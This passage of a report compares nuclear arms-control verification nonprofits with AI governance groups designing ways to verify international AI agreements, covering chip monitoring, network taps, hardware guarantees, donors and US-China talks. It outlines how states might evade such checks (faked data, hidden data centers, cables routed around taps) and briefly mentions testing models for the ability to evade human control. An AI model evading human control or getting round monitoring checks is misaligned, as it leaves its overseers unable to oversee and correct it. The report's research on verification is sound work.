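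The large majorities are also easy to misread, because a state can vote for a study group without admitting any inspectors. The 2025 vote came only months before New START expired. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) describes the purpose of verification as enabling evidence-based judgments about compliance. The UN group can improve the methods for gathering that evidence, but there is currently no nuclear arms reduction agreement to verify.

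### Verification without a treaty or without inspectors

With treaties lacking, some researchers asked what states could verify without them. In a 2025 UNIDIR report, Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig proposed "demonstrative verification", in which a state voluntarily proves to an international audience that it is keeping a promise. The state would publish a detailed procedure, rely on open data instead of secret intelligence, and possibly invite independent observers. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, summarizes the idea.

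It would work best for showing that weapons are absent. Suppose a state promises to keep no warheads at a group of storage bunkers. The state could let observers bring in radiation detectors without much risk to its secrets, because an empty bunker contains no warhead design to protect. An organization such as VERTIC could do this without the clearance that an observer at a real dismantlement would need.

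Much would depend on who chose the bunkers. If a state had 50 of them and secretly kept warheads in five, observers who inspected ten at random would have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one that held warheads. If the state picked the ten, it could make the chance zero. A convincing demonstration therefore requires the state to give up some control, though no treaty makes it do so. Observers would also learn nothing about places the state had not mentioned.

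The Federation of American Scientists, which had studied warhead dismantlement with Soviet scientists in the late 1980s, proposed using satellites and other remote sensors instead of on-site inspectors. The inspected country would cooperate to make the necessary observations possible. For example, one country could name a missile silo, and the other could open its lid when a satellite was due to pass overhead, so that the first country could check whether the silo held a missile.

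A scheme like this avoids disputes over visas and keeps foreigners out of military bases, so governments might accept it when relations are too poor for ordinary inspections. It would suit a limit on missiles, bombers or launchers, such as the voluntary limit of 700. It would be much less useful for verifying the limit on all warheads that Gottemoeller recommended. A satellite image of an open silo does not show how many warheads sit under the missile's nose cone, and no satellite can confirm what is inside a closed container in a bunker. The host could install cameras or detectors there and transmit the readings, but the other side would have to trust equipment it had not seen installed.

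## 2023–2026: AI governance nonprofits draft verification agendas

Satellite images can show a large data center but not what its computers are calculating. Since 2023, nonprofits and university institutes have drafted plans for checking such calculations under a future international agreement on AI, and private donors have started paying for prototypes. The United States and China discussed AI risks at three summits in 2026, but the understandings they announced did not include inspections of each other's data centers.

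### What an agreement might limit

A developer trains an AI model by using thousands of specialized chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. When people use the finished model, chips run it to produce answers, a stage called inference. An agreement could apply to either stage, for example by capping the number of calculations in a training run or by forbidding uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

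An international AI agreement could also require developers to measure how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe such a rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They note that inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed the rule, but not that it had made anyone safer.

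Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, while the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies have large numbers of the best chips. These companies usually keep them together in large data centers.

This could change because some graphics chips sold to consumers are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, and developers may learn to spread a training run across many small sites. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could do under the cap what once took eight times as much computing.

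### Oxford: what states could verify, and when

In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an institute of the University of Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025). The report examines which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
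|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

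These are judgments rather than trial results, but they rest on deliberately difficult assumptions, namely that developers could train models at scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that future treaties might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

Rules on data centers are hard to verify because an inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the report. A state would also refuse to let others examine its models, data and code. The report therefore calls for two things that do not yet exist.

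One is hardware that only records evidence of what a data center computes. The other is a neutral data center that the parties build, guard and inspect together. A state would feed its secret data into computers there, and programs that both sides had examined would check whether the work followed the rules. Neither side would see the other's data. The parties would also have to agree on where to put the center, since the host country could seize it if the agreement broke down.

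Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already do part of this work through confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and receive only the result. But both parties must trust the chip, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also propose placing recording devices on the network cables outside the chip. These devices can use older, simpler electronics, which rival states could manufacture together.

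The report suggests that states might design, build and deploy external devices in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. It also acknowledges many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network devices on a large scale. Nobody has tested whether several months would be enough.

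Their seven-part research agenda includes finding out whether confidential computing can survive attacks by the most capable governments and drawing up a realistic plan for the neutral data center, both tasks for engineers. They also suggest studying data centers in movable containers, which a military could let inspectors verify and then take to a secret location while monitoring continued.

### RAND: six ways to catch a violation

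RAND is a large nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Baker, Kulp and Heim of RAND wrote its 2025 working paper with two outside researchers after interviewing 18 experts. RAND released the paper before formal peer review. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

The paper divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state produced its declared models as it claims, and that those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test. They must also account for all the computing at known data centers and check that the state has no hidden ones.

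Six "layers" would provide evidence for these tasks. Security features inside the chips could log their activity. Devices on network cables could copy the data moving between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity such as power use, to reveal work that the state had not declared. The other three layers depend on people. States could protect whistleblowers, interview AI workers and use their own intelligence agencies.

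The layers would back one another up, like the methods in NTI's "system of systems", and the paper describes them as largely independent. But both the network devices and the power sensors would probably need a small, physically secure cluster of computers to analyze their data, and a state that corrupted the design of these clusters might weaken both layers.

Baker and colleagues think that states could start whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a government that chose loyal staff. They expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Their list of unsolved problems includes checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design, detecting data that a state has faked to fool a check, and building enclosures that show tampering. They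 ask for research money, pilot programs and red teams to solve these problems.

They also warn that a government could use the same equipment to steal trade secrets or to control who may use computers. For tools that can shut a chip down as well as monitor it, they suggest requiring several parties to approve each action.

### MIRI and IAPS: two smaller nonprofits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its technical governance team studies the agreement MIRI wants, which would stop the development of AI more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft of this agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but people could keep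 using existing AI systems that are safe.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification focuses on locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. It lists both simple and advanced methods, beginning with in-person inspections of data centers.

MIRI published six verification and governance papers in May and June 2026, according to its research list. One examined whether spreading training across many sites would defeat limits based on large data centers. Another looked for signs of hidden training in chips' routine performance readings. A third covered MIRI's proposed ban on research, which is probably the hardest part of its plan to verify because researchers can have ideas without using many chips.

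The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit think tank, works more on policies that governments could adopt soon. It has published a paper on verifying where exported AI chips go. Its *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a permanent channel with a coordinating group and technical subgroups, whose work would include consultations after an incident. IAPS modeled the channel on an existing forum in which American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea.

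The United States already has a use for verification research, even before any treaty exists, because it wants to know whether chips restricted by its export controls have reached China. But Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept a device first developed to enforce American restrictions on their country.

The four bodies share many people. The Oxford report's 27 authors include one researcher from MIRI and, according to IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, two from IAPS. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the RAND paper. So when these groups reach similar conclusions, they are not independently confirming one another. Oxford also recruited authors from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and SIPRI, both of which have worked on nuclear arms control for decades.

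### One mechanism, from declaration to check

In June 2026, Naci Cankaya of MIRI published the most detailed of these designs, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It describes equipment that technicians could add to existing data centers. The example below follows one check through the system.

Suppose a state declares that one of its data centers runs only one particular model, which has passed the required safety tests. When the state registered the model, it gave the other side a hash of it, which serves as a cryptographic commitment like those proposed for warhead records. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file.

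Technicians then attach devices called network taps to the cables between the servers. Each tap copies the passing data, calculates a hash of every record, signs the hash and sends only that to the foreign verifier. The host state keeps the full records at the site.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host must load the matching records onto computers with no outside connection, in a secure evaluation room at the data center. These computers first check that each record still produces the original hash, which it would not if the host had changed the record afterward. They then rerun the calculation with the registered model and compare the answers, which would differ if the host had used another model. The verifier receives only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, much as inspectors using an information barrier see only a light.

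The rerun must reproduce the original answer, but AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same problem because of how they round numbers. In another paper that June, MIRI's researchers reported that software could predict these rounding decisions and reproduce the answer exactly. This removes one obstacle to the design, although a full data center has many more sources of error than rounding.

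Because Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust each other's chips, each side would rely on simple computers it made itself and compare their results with those of other machines. Both sides could inspect the simple electrical parts that control which information leaves the room. People would still have to guard the building, because somebody could route a cable around the taps. The plan calls for continuously monitoring everyone who enters and for using sensors to detect radio or sound signals carrying data out.

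Random checks can work because a state that has signed an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret. They deter cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss the state would suffer from it, exceeds what the state expects to gain. Suppose the verifier checks one record in a thousand. A state that runs 100 forbidden jobs has a 9.5 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance is over 99 percent. The calculation assumes that every check of a forbidden job exposes it, which nobody has shown.

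The large number of checks would also cause false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened two million, and a harmless fault spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would see about two apparent violations a day. A cheating state could dismiss a real violation as another fault. Before relying on the system, the parties would have to measure the normal error rate and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

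Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and wants technicians to be able to install it within weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system and measured its cost. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, asks specialists to point out mistakes, and says its analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

The system also works only at data centers that the verifier knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, has the same limit. It leaves to others both undeclared chips and the question of whether the recorded work followed the rules. A treaty would therefore need a baseline declaration of chips and a way to look for any that a state had left out.

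### Donors pay for prototypes

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant recommendations for wealthy donors, opened the first large private grant round for this kind of hardware. It invited proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A chip with this protection would have a second processor that checked every job against agreed rules before the main processor ran it. If someone tried to tamper with the chip, it would disable itself. The parties to an agreement could update the rules together.

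In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for working prototypes within 12 months. It wanted the components to move up engineers' technology readiness scale from levels 2–4 (an idea or a laboratory test) to levels 6–7 (a prototype that works in realistic conditions). The fund offered to consider extra payments for teams that finished early, and it required most grantees to publish their designs for anyone to use.

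The fund recommended $4.1 million in grants in this round, slightly more than it had expected. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, provided $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson provided $0.4 million. The fund warned that some of the grants might not go through.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the recipients. The largest single grant was $1,229,000 for Amodo Design, a British engineering firm. Earendil, another company, was to get $1,342,000 for two projects, and TamperSec, which works on tamper protection for hardware, was to get $461,000. These three companies accounted for about three-quarters of the money. Most of the rest was for universities, led by the University of Southern California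 with $512,000. The groups that wrote the main policy agendas were not among the recipients, so this round funded engineering rather than more policy reports.

A second call, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, was open until June 2025. Longview, which also runs one of the newer nuclear grant programs, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It offered to fund prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, attempts to break existing security features, a new research organization for flexHEGs, and workshops. It preferred devices that engineers could add to chips already in use.

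Longview's call describes one device that could be ready relatively soon and would verify where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. A signal in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply travel faster than light. Longview wanted accuracy of about 100 to 500 kilometers, which could show that a chip was in the right country, but not which building it was in or what it was doing.

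These sums can pay for a prototype but not a verification system. In a data center with $10 billion of hardware, even Cankaya's ideal target of 1 percent would come to $100 million, about 24 times the whole 2024 grant round. Governments or AI companies would have to pay for installation.

### What engineers have built

By 2026 some of the work had progressed from written proposals to hardware. Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Like Cankaya's design, the system used network taps and repeated calculations to check what the chips had done. Amodo was also working on wiping a chip's memory, measuring power use and calculating hashes of network data.

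Amodo's pilot adds equipment to ordinary chips, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund had asked two years earlier for guarantees built into the chips themselves. The Oxford and Longview documents also favored additions to existing machines. Replacing the chips in the world's data centers would take years, and nobody knows when governments might want an agreement.

Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a second test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A separate team, paid by a government, tries to defeat the equipment. It controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo is the source for both projects and has a commercial interest in the field, but Lucid's arrangement is good because a company that tests its own device has a reason to choose easy attacks. The nuclear exercises in Norway had also shown how little a friendly trial can establish about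 cheating.

Anthropic has also given outsiders some access. It worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. According to Lawfare, the three organizations demonstrated how the parties to a check could inspect each other's code. Lawfare argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see, because engineers can write a program that keeps and transmits only the agreed result.

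The demonstration provides better evidence than a proposal, since a company, a government institute and a nonprofit all had to approve the arrangements. But all three wanted it to succeed, whereas American and Chinese engineers would inspect each other's code expecting to find traps, and the code would run on machines whose chips one side might distrust.

### Unofficial talks and a letter from AI workers

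Scientists from China and Western countries have discussed verification in unofficial dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum supports, met in Venice in 2024. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Harack and colleagues cite the meeting as evidence that academics see a particular need for AI verification.

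On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and compare three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the United States and China could develop the methods together so that both would trust them. They acknowledge that the methods are at different stages of maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more testing and more contact with officials and companies.

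This joint work addresses a problem that the American and British agendas cannot solve alone. Norwegian scientists had argued that countries would distrust an information barrier they had not helped build, and Chinese officials could object to a network tap from California for the same reason. However, having Chinese co-authors does not commit the Chinese government, and writing a paper together is much easier than sharing a test site.

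The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that the two countries divide the work between official and unofficial channels. Governments could exchange limited information about new threats, while nongovernmental experts discussed less sensitive subjects. Carnegie thought that methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most useful things to share.

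On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodo described the signatories as leading figures from all the major AI developers.

Their support matters politically because they know the technology and work for companies that an agreement would restrict. This makes it harder for officials to dismiss verification as the idea of outsiders who oppose AI. But the letter was a request for government action and provided no money, and an employee usually cannot open a company's data center to inspectors. A company could help verification research more directly by offering one working cluster as a test site.

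Before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that researchers needed time to improve their control of AI. It wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement on the subject after their meeting.

### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

The official dialogue between the United States and China dates from their presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In September, after a second meeting, in Washington, both sides went further and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

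That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November the system was not yet working, and senior officials still relied mainly on contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use the next talks to work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems.

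The proposed system resembles the incident channel that IAPS recommended, and sharing test methods is close to what Carnegie had suggested. Neither resemblance shows that a think tank caused the policy. Governments have used hotlines for decades and could have thought of this one themselves.

At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Xi said China and the United States should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

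Under the Oxford table's categories, the two countries could already verify an exchange of test methods, as long as each accepts that the other might misuse what it learns. The promise about military decisions falls into the hardest category, because an inspector would have to know what software a weapon was running and how its operators used it in combat, and few militaries would reveal either. The presidents could still make that promise, but neither could tell whether the other was keeping it.

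Competition over chips continued throughout these talks. On November 15 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, with measures against theft and smuggling. The next day the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US government therefore has more immediate uses for tools that locate chips than for tools that would let China check an American data center.

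Trump also rejected the kind of agreement MIRI has drafted. In a speech at the Shenzhen summit, he acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but he opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An exchange of warnings and test methods would still give technical experts from both countries a reason to meet. They could begin with the narrower question of whether two laboratories get the same result when they run the same test on the same model.

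## How the leverage of nuclear and AI nonprofits compares

A private organization has leverage if it can get governments to do more than its own money could pay for. NTI's $50 million for the fuel bank had leverage because it was conditional on governments adding another $100 million. AI nonprofits hope to do something similar for verification. They can experiment more freely than the nuclear groups could, but they need the cooperation of companies as well as governments.

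| | Nuclear groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the thing to be verified | Needed a government's permission to go near a warhead | Can buy chips and servers, but need companies and states for large data centers |
| Money | Small beside government programs | Small beside government and company budgets |
| Government sponsor | Norway, Britain, Germany and the US State Department | Limited help, mainly from Britain |
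| Rival states | Soviet scientists were full partners; Russia and China later stayed outside the IPNDV | Chinese researchers join dialogues and co-write papers |
| Independence from funders | Governments and foundations paid, and influenced the choice of questions | A few large donors pay, and some have invested in AI companies |
| Continuity of staff | Long careers, with fewer foundations now supporting them | Many recruits to AI policy, but few verification engineers |

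### What AI groups can test without permission

An AI nonprofit can buy a few servers, attach a network tap to the cables and spend a year trying to fool it. No nuclear group could experiment on a real warhead this way. Even the British and Norwegian governments had to use a mock weapon when they practiced together. Nuclear groups had more freedom to monitor test explosions. VERTIC, for example, didn't need anyone's permission to watch the Chinese test site.

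The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues listed in 2025 suggest that a nonprofit can do some of the research with chips it buys, but not all of it. With ordinary equipment, engineers can design network taps, build server enclosures that reveal tampering and develop tests for faked data. Other tasks depend on chip companies. Researchers need the design files to check a finished chip against its design, and more secure designs will help only if the leading manufacturers adopt them. Rival states would also have to agree on how to guard the small clusters that analyze the data.

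The list has no tasks for whistleblower programs or interviews, the methods that states could probably start using soonest. Nonprofits can therefore contribute most to the methods that will take longest to develop.

There is still a good reason to begin early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning one step must finish before the next can start. Extra money in a crisis would not speed up such work much.

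A prototype on a few purchased servers also provides little evidence of how the equipment would work in a data center with thousands of chips running a company's newest model, and it doesn't face a realistic opponent. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that serious attempts to defeat the equipment require experience of hacking at the level of a national government. The people with that experience mostly work for intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, so AI groups will eventually have to ask governments for help too.

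### Small budgets and reluctant sponsors

Milton runs Amodo, the engineering firm that received the largest grant in the 2024 hardware round. In August 2026 he estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counted about 15 full-time engineers working on it. Low figures help his case for more funding, and he admits to "talking our own book", but his estimates are consistent with the size of the known grant rounds.

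Donors have given AI policy far more than this. GovAI, a nonprofit research institute based in London, spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is roughly £9 million, more than half of Milton's upper estimate for all verification engineering to date. GovAI's main research programs that year covered subjects such as companies' safety rules, biological risks and the labor market, but not treaty verification.

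Governments have larger budgets than nonprofits, but not always by much. The main US center for testing AI models has $15 million a year and Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main US office for nuclear monitoring and verification research had more than $500 million in 2020. The nuclear nonprofits were adding to decades of work by government laboratories. AI nonprofits have less earlier work to draw on, so a modest grant can have more influence on which methods engineers develop, but nobody else will do the work if the grant ends.

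Company budgets are much larger than either, and donors would have to leave large-scale installation to companies or governments.

A government sponsor can do things donors cannot, such as invite other governments and permit entry to sensitive sites. In the nuclear case, the sponsor also owned the warheads. The US government does not own the leading AI models, and Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to it. As a sponsor, it might therefore need new powers over American companies before it could offer China much information.

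One advantage of private ownership for nonprofits is that a company can open a cluster to outside engineers without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic gave outsiders some access this way for its demonstration with OpenMined and the AI Security Institute. But a company can also withdraw that access at any time.

### Working with rival states

NRDC's partner in Moscow, the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a state institution that could get the government's approval. AI nonprofits will probably need a similar partner in China. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups there have almost no money, although the country has hundreds of billionaires. China's 2016 Charity Law places charity work under Communist Party leadership, and the government wants donors to fund social services it approves of rather than groups that set their own political agendas.

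A joint test site would therefore probably involve a Chinese university, company or state institute. This partner could speak to officials more easily than an independent charity, but the Chinese government could interrupt the project at any time, as the Soviet government did with NRDC's stations.

Rivals can share AI verification research more easily than warhead research in one respect. A careless warhead inspection could help another country build a bomb. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), most AI verification research does little to make a rival's AI more capable, though some tools might reveal properties of a model that its developers had not noticed. American chip restrictions might still prevent Chinese engineers from using the same test equipment as their American colleagues.

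Private donors can also help keep experts from rival countries talking when their governments barely are. From January 2022 to December 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran a dialogue on nuclear risks between experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on AI, helped pay for it, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). The dialogue continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it included Russia and China, which are missing from the IPNDV. But the participants only had to talk, which required much less from their governments than sharing equipment would have.

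### Donors with shares in AI companies

The governments and foundations that funded nuclear groups had political interests in the subject. Some donors to AI groups also have a financial interest in it. Jaan Tallinn, who provided about two-thirds of the money in the 2024 hardware round, led Anthropic's first large investment round in May 2021. Anthropic's announcement of that investment round also listed Dustin Moskovitz as an investor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

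GovAI lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview as its institutional donors for 2025. Tallinn is a major funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so at least two of the three have close ties to early investors in Anthropic. GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its former fellows now work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

It is unclear which way these ties would bias the research, because an investor could have reasons to favor or oppose verification, depending on the agreement. A strict limit on training would probably reduce the value of an AI company's shares. But a rule that bound every company might benefit one that already spent heavily on safety, because its competitors would have to do the same.

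The donors and organizations have answered this concern only in part. Tallinn has said he invests in AI companies partly to argue for safety from inside them. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, a pause that would have applied to Anthropic. He has also supported MIRI, which wants to stop the development of AI more capable than humans. These choices are hard to explain as attempts to protect an investment.

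GovAI publishes its donors' names and describes its research and advice as independent. Its annual report does not cover what those donors own or how the institute would handle a conflict of interest. Milton responds to this concern about Amodo by saying that the firm chose this business because it considers the work vitally important. That may well be true, but customers and governments should still ask someone else to test Amodo's equipment.

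The ties matter most in choosing projects, as they did in nuclear research. An investor in an AI company may prefer to fund monitoring equipment that companies could accept rather than a study of how inspectors could catch them cheating. If AI shares keep rising, the same donors will have more to give, and verification research could depend even more on the industry it is supposed to help check.

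### Careers between nonprofits and government

Corey Hinderstein's career shows that a nuclear nonprofit can give a government experienced staff as well as reports. NTI paid her to work on verification during years when few government jobs involved it. She led NTI's verification study and helped launch the IPNDV. In 2021 she took charge of nuclear nonproliferation at the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, and she later moved to the Carnegie Endowment.

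Other specialists moved in the opposite direction, from government to nonprofits. Nikolai Sokov helped negotiate several nuclear treaties while working for the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry, and later became a senior fellow at the VCDNP in Vienna. One of his colleagues there spent 15 years at the US State Department, where his work included the IPNDV. Such people can tell younger researchers why negotiators rejected an idea 30 years ago, since those reasons are often missing from a treaty's text.

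These careers depended on patient donors. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, credits the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation with making his career possible. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, written after MacArthur announced its exit, he argues that foundations should count each year without a nuclear disaster as a success. But nobody can tell how many disasters a grant prevented, so almost any program would count as a success by this standard. His point about careers is easier to support, since institutes need money to keep their specialists.

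In AI, people who move between nonprofits and government often work at a company in between. Jade Leung helped lead GovAI in its early years and then worked on governance at OpenAI, where she supported Baker's study of nuclear verification. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, worked on loan to the British Cabinet Office and later helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

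A regulator who has worked at an AI company knows what its engineers can do and what they tend to leave out, but may also share some of the company's assumptions. The nuclear field had a similar problem, because many of its best independent experts came from weapons laboratories.

The AI groups attract many applicants. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and about 60 percent of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But most of those former fellows work on policy. If Milton's count is right, the world has 15 full-time verification engineers, and the field would lose a fifth of them if three took jobs at AI companies. Nuclear weapons specialists had fewer private employers competing for them.

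### What AI authors take from the nuclear record

The most detailed comparison is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He wrote most of it as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and noted that the views in it were not necessarily the company's. Baker looked at agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, to limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and to ban nuclear tests. He found that the strongest verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failures.

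Weaker verification systems had failed to stop Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria from building secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting the ones they had declared. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's program, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, and many states later accepted an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors wider access.

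Baker concluded that states could manage the main difficulties of verifying large AI training runs, which he expected to be secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents. To prepare, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

He based the advice about starting small on the history of nuclear inspections. The IAEA inspected only research reactors at first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, under a 1987 treaty, before inspections of long-range missiles. The inspections under the 1987 treaty were already demanding. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish center for research on nuclear disarmament, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for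 thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Nonprofits can help with the engineering, but only states can give inspectors the right to enter a building. Baker also has few cases for judging the strongest nuclear verification systems, because he knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat them. If there were three attempts and inspectors had only a 50 percent chance of catching each, they would still catch all three one time in eight (0.5³). A perfect record over three cases is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable.

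*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five international arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. It concluded that verification is essential, and that agreements need to adapt to new technology and reward members for joining. Its clearest negative example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union, a member, secretly ran a large weapons program until defectors revealed it.

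Their cases also include a private group, although they draw no lesson from it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition organization publicly revealed part of Iran's secret nuclear program, and IAEA inspections followed. An outside group can sometimes show inspectors where to look, even if it has political motives and someone else must check its claim.

Most writers on AI governance have studied treaties and international inspectorates rather than the private groups that prepared methods for them. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the IAEA's tools one by one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which shares four authors with the five case studies, calls for research on how a new verification agency might divide power among countries and settle disputes. These questions are useful to governments drafting a treaty, but a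 nonprofit deciding what to do next year could learn more from NRDC, VERTIC and NTI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things, and trained experts can check the measurements against agreed standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way of detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand how AI models work internally, but experts do not yet agree on what would count as conclusive evidence. This is a strong objection to an agreement that models must be safe, but a weaker one to an agreement that limits how many chips a state may use for training, because inspectors can count chips.

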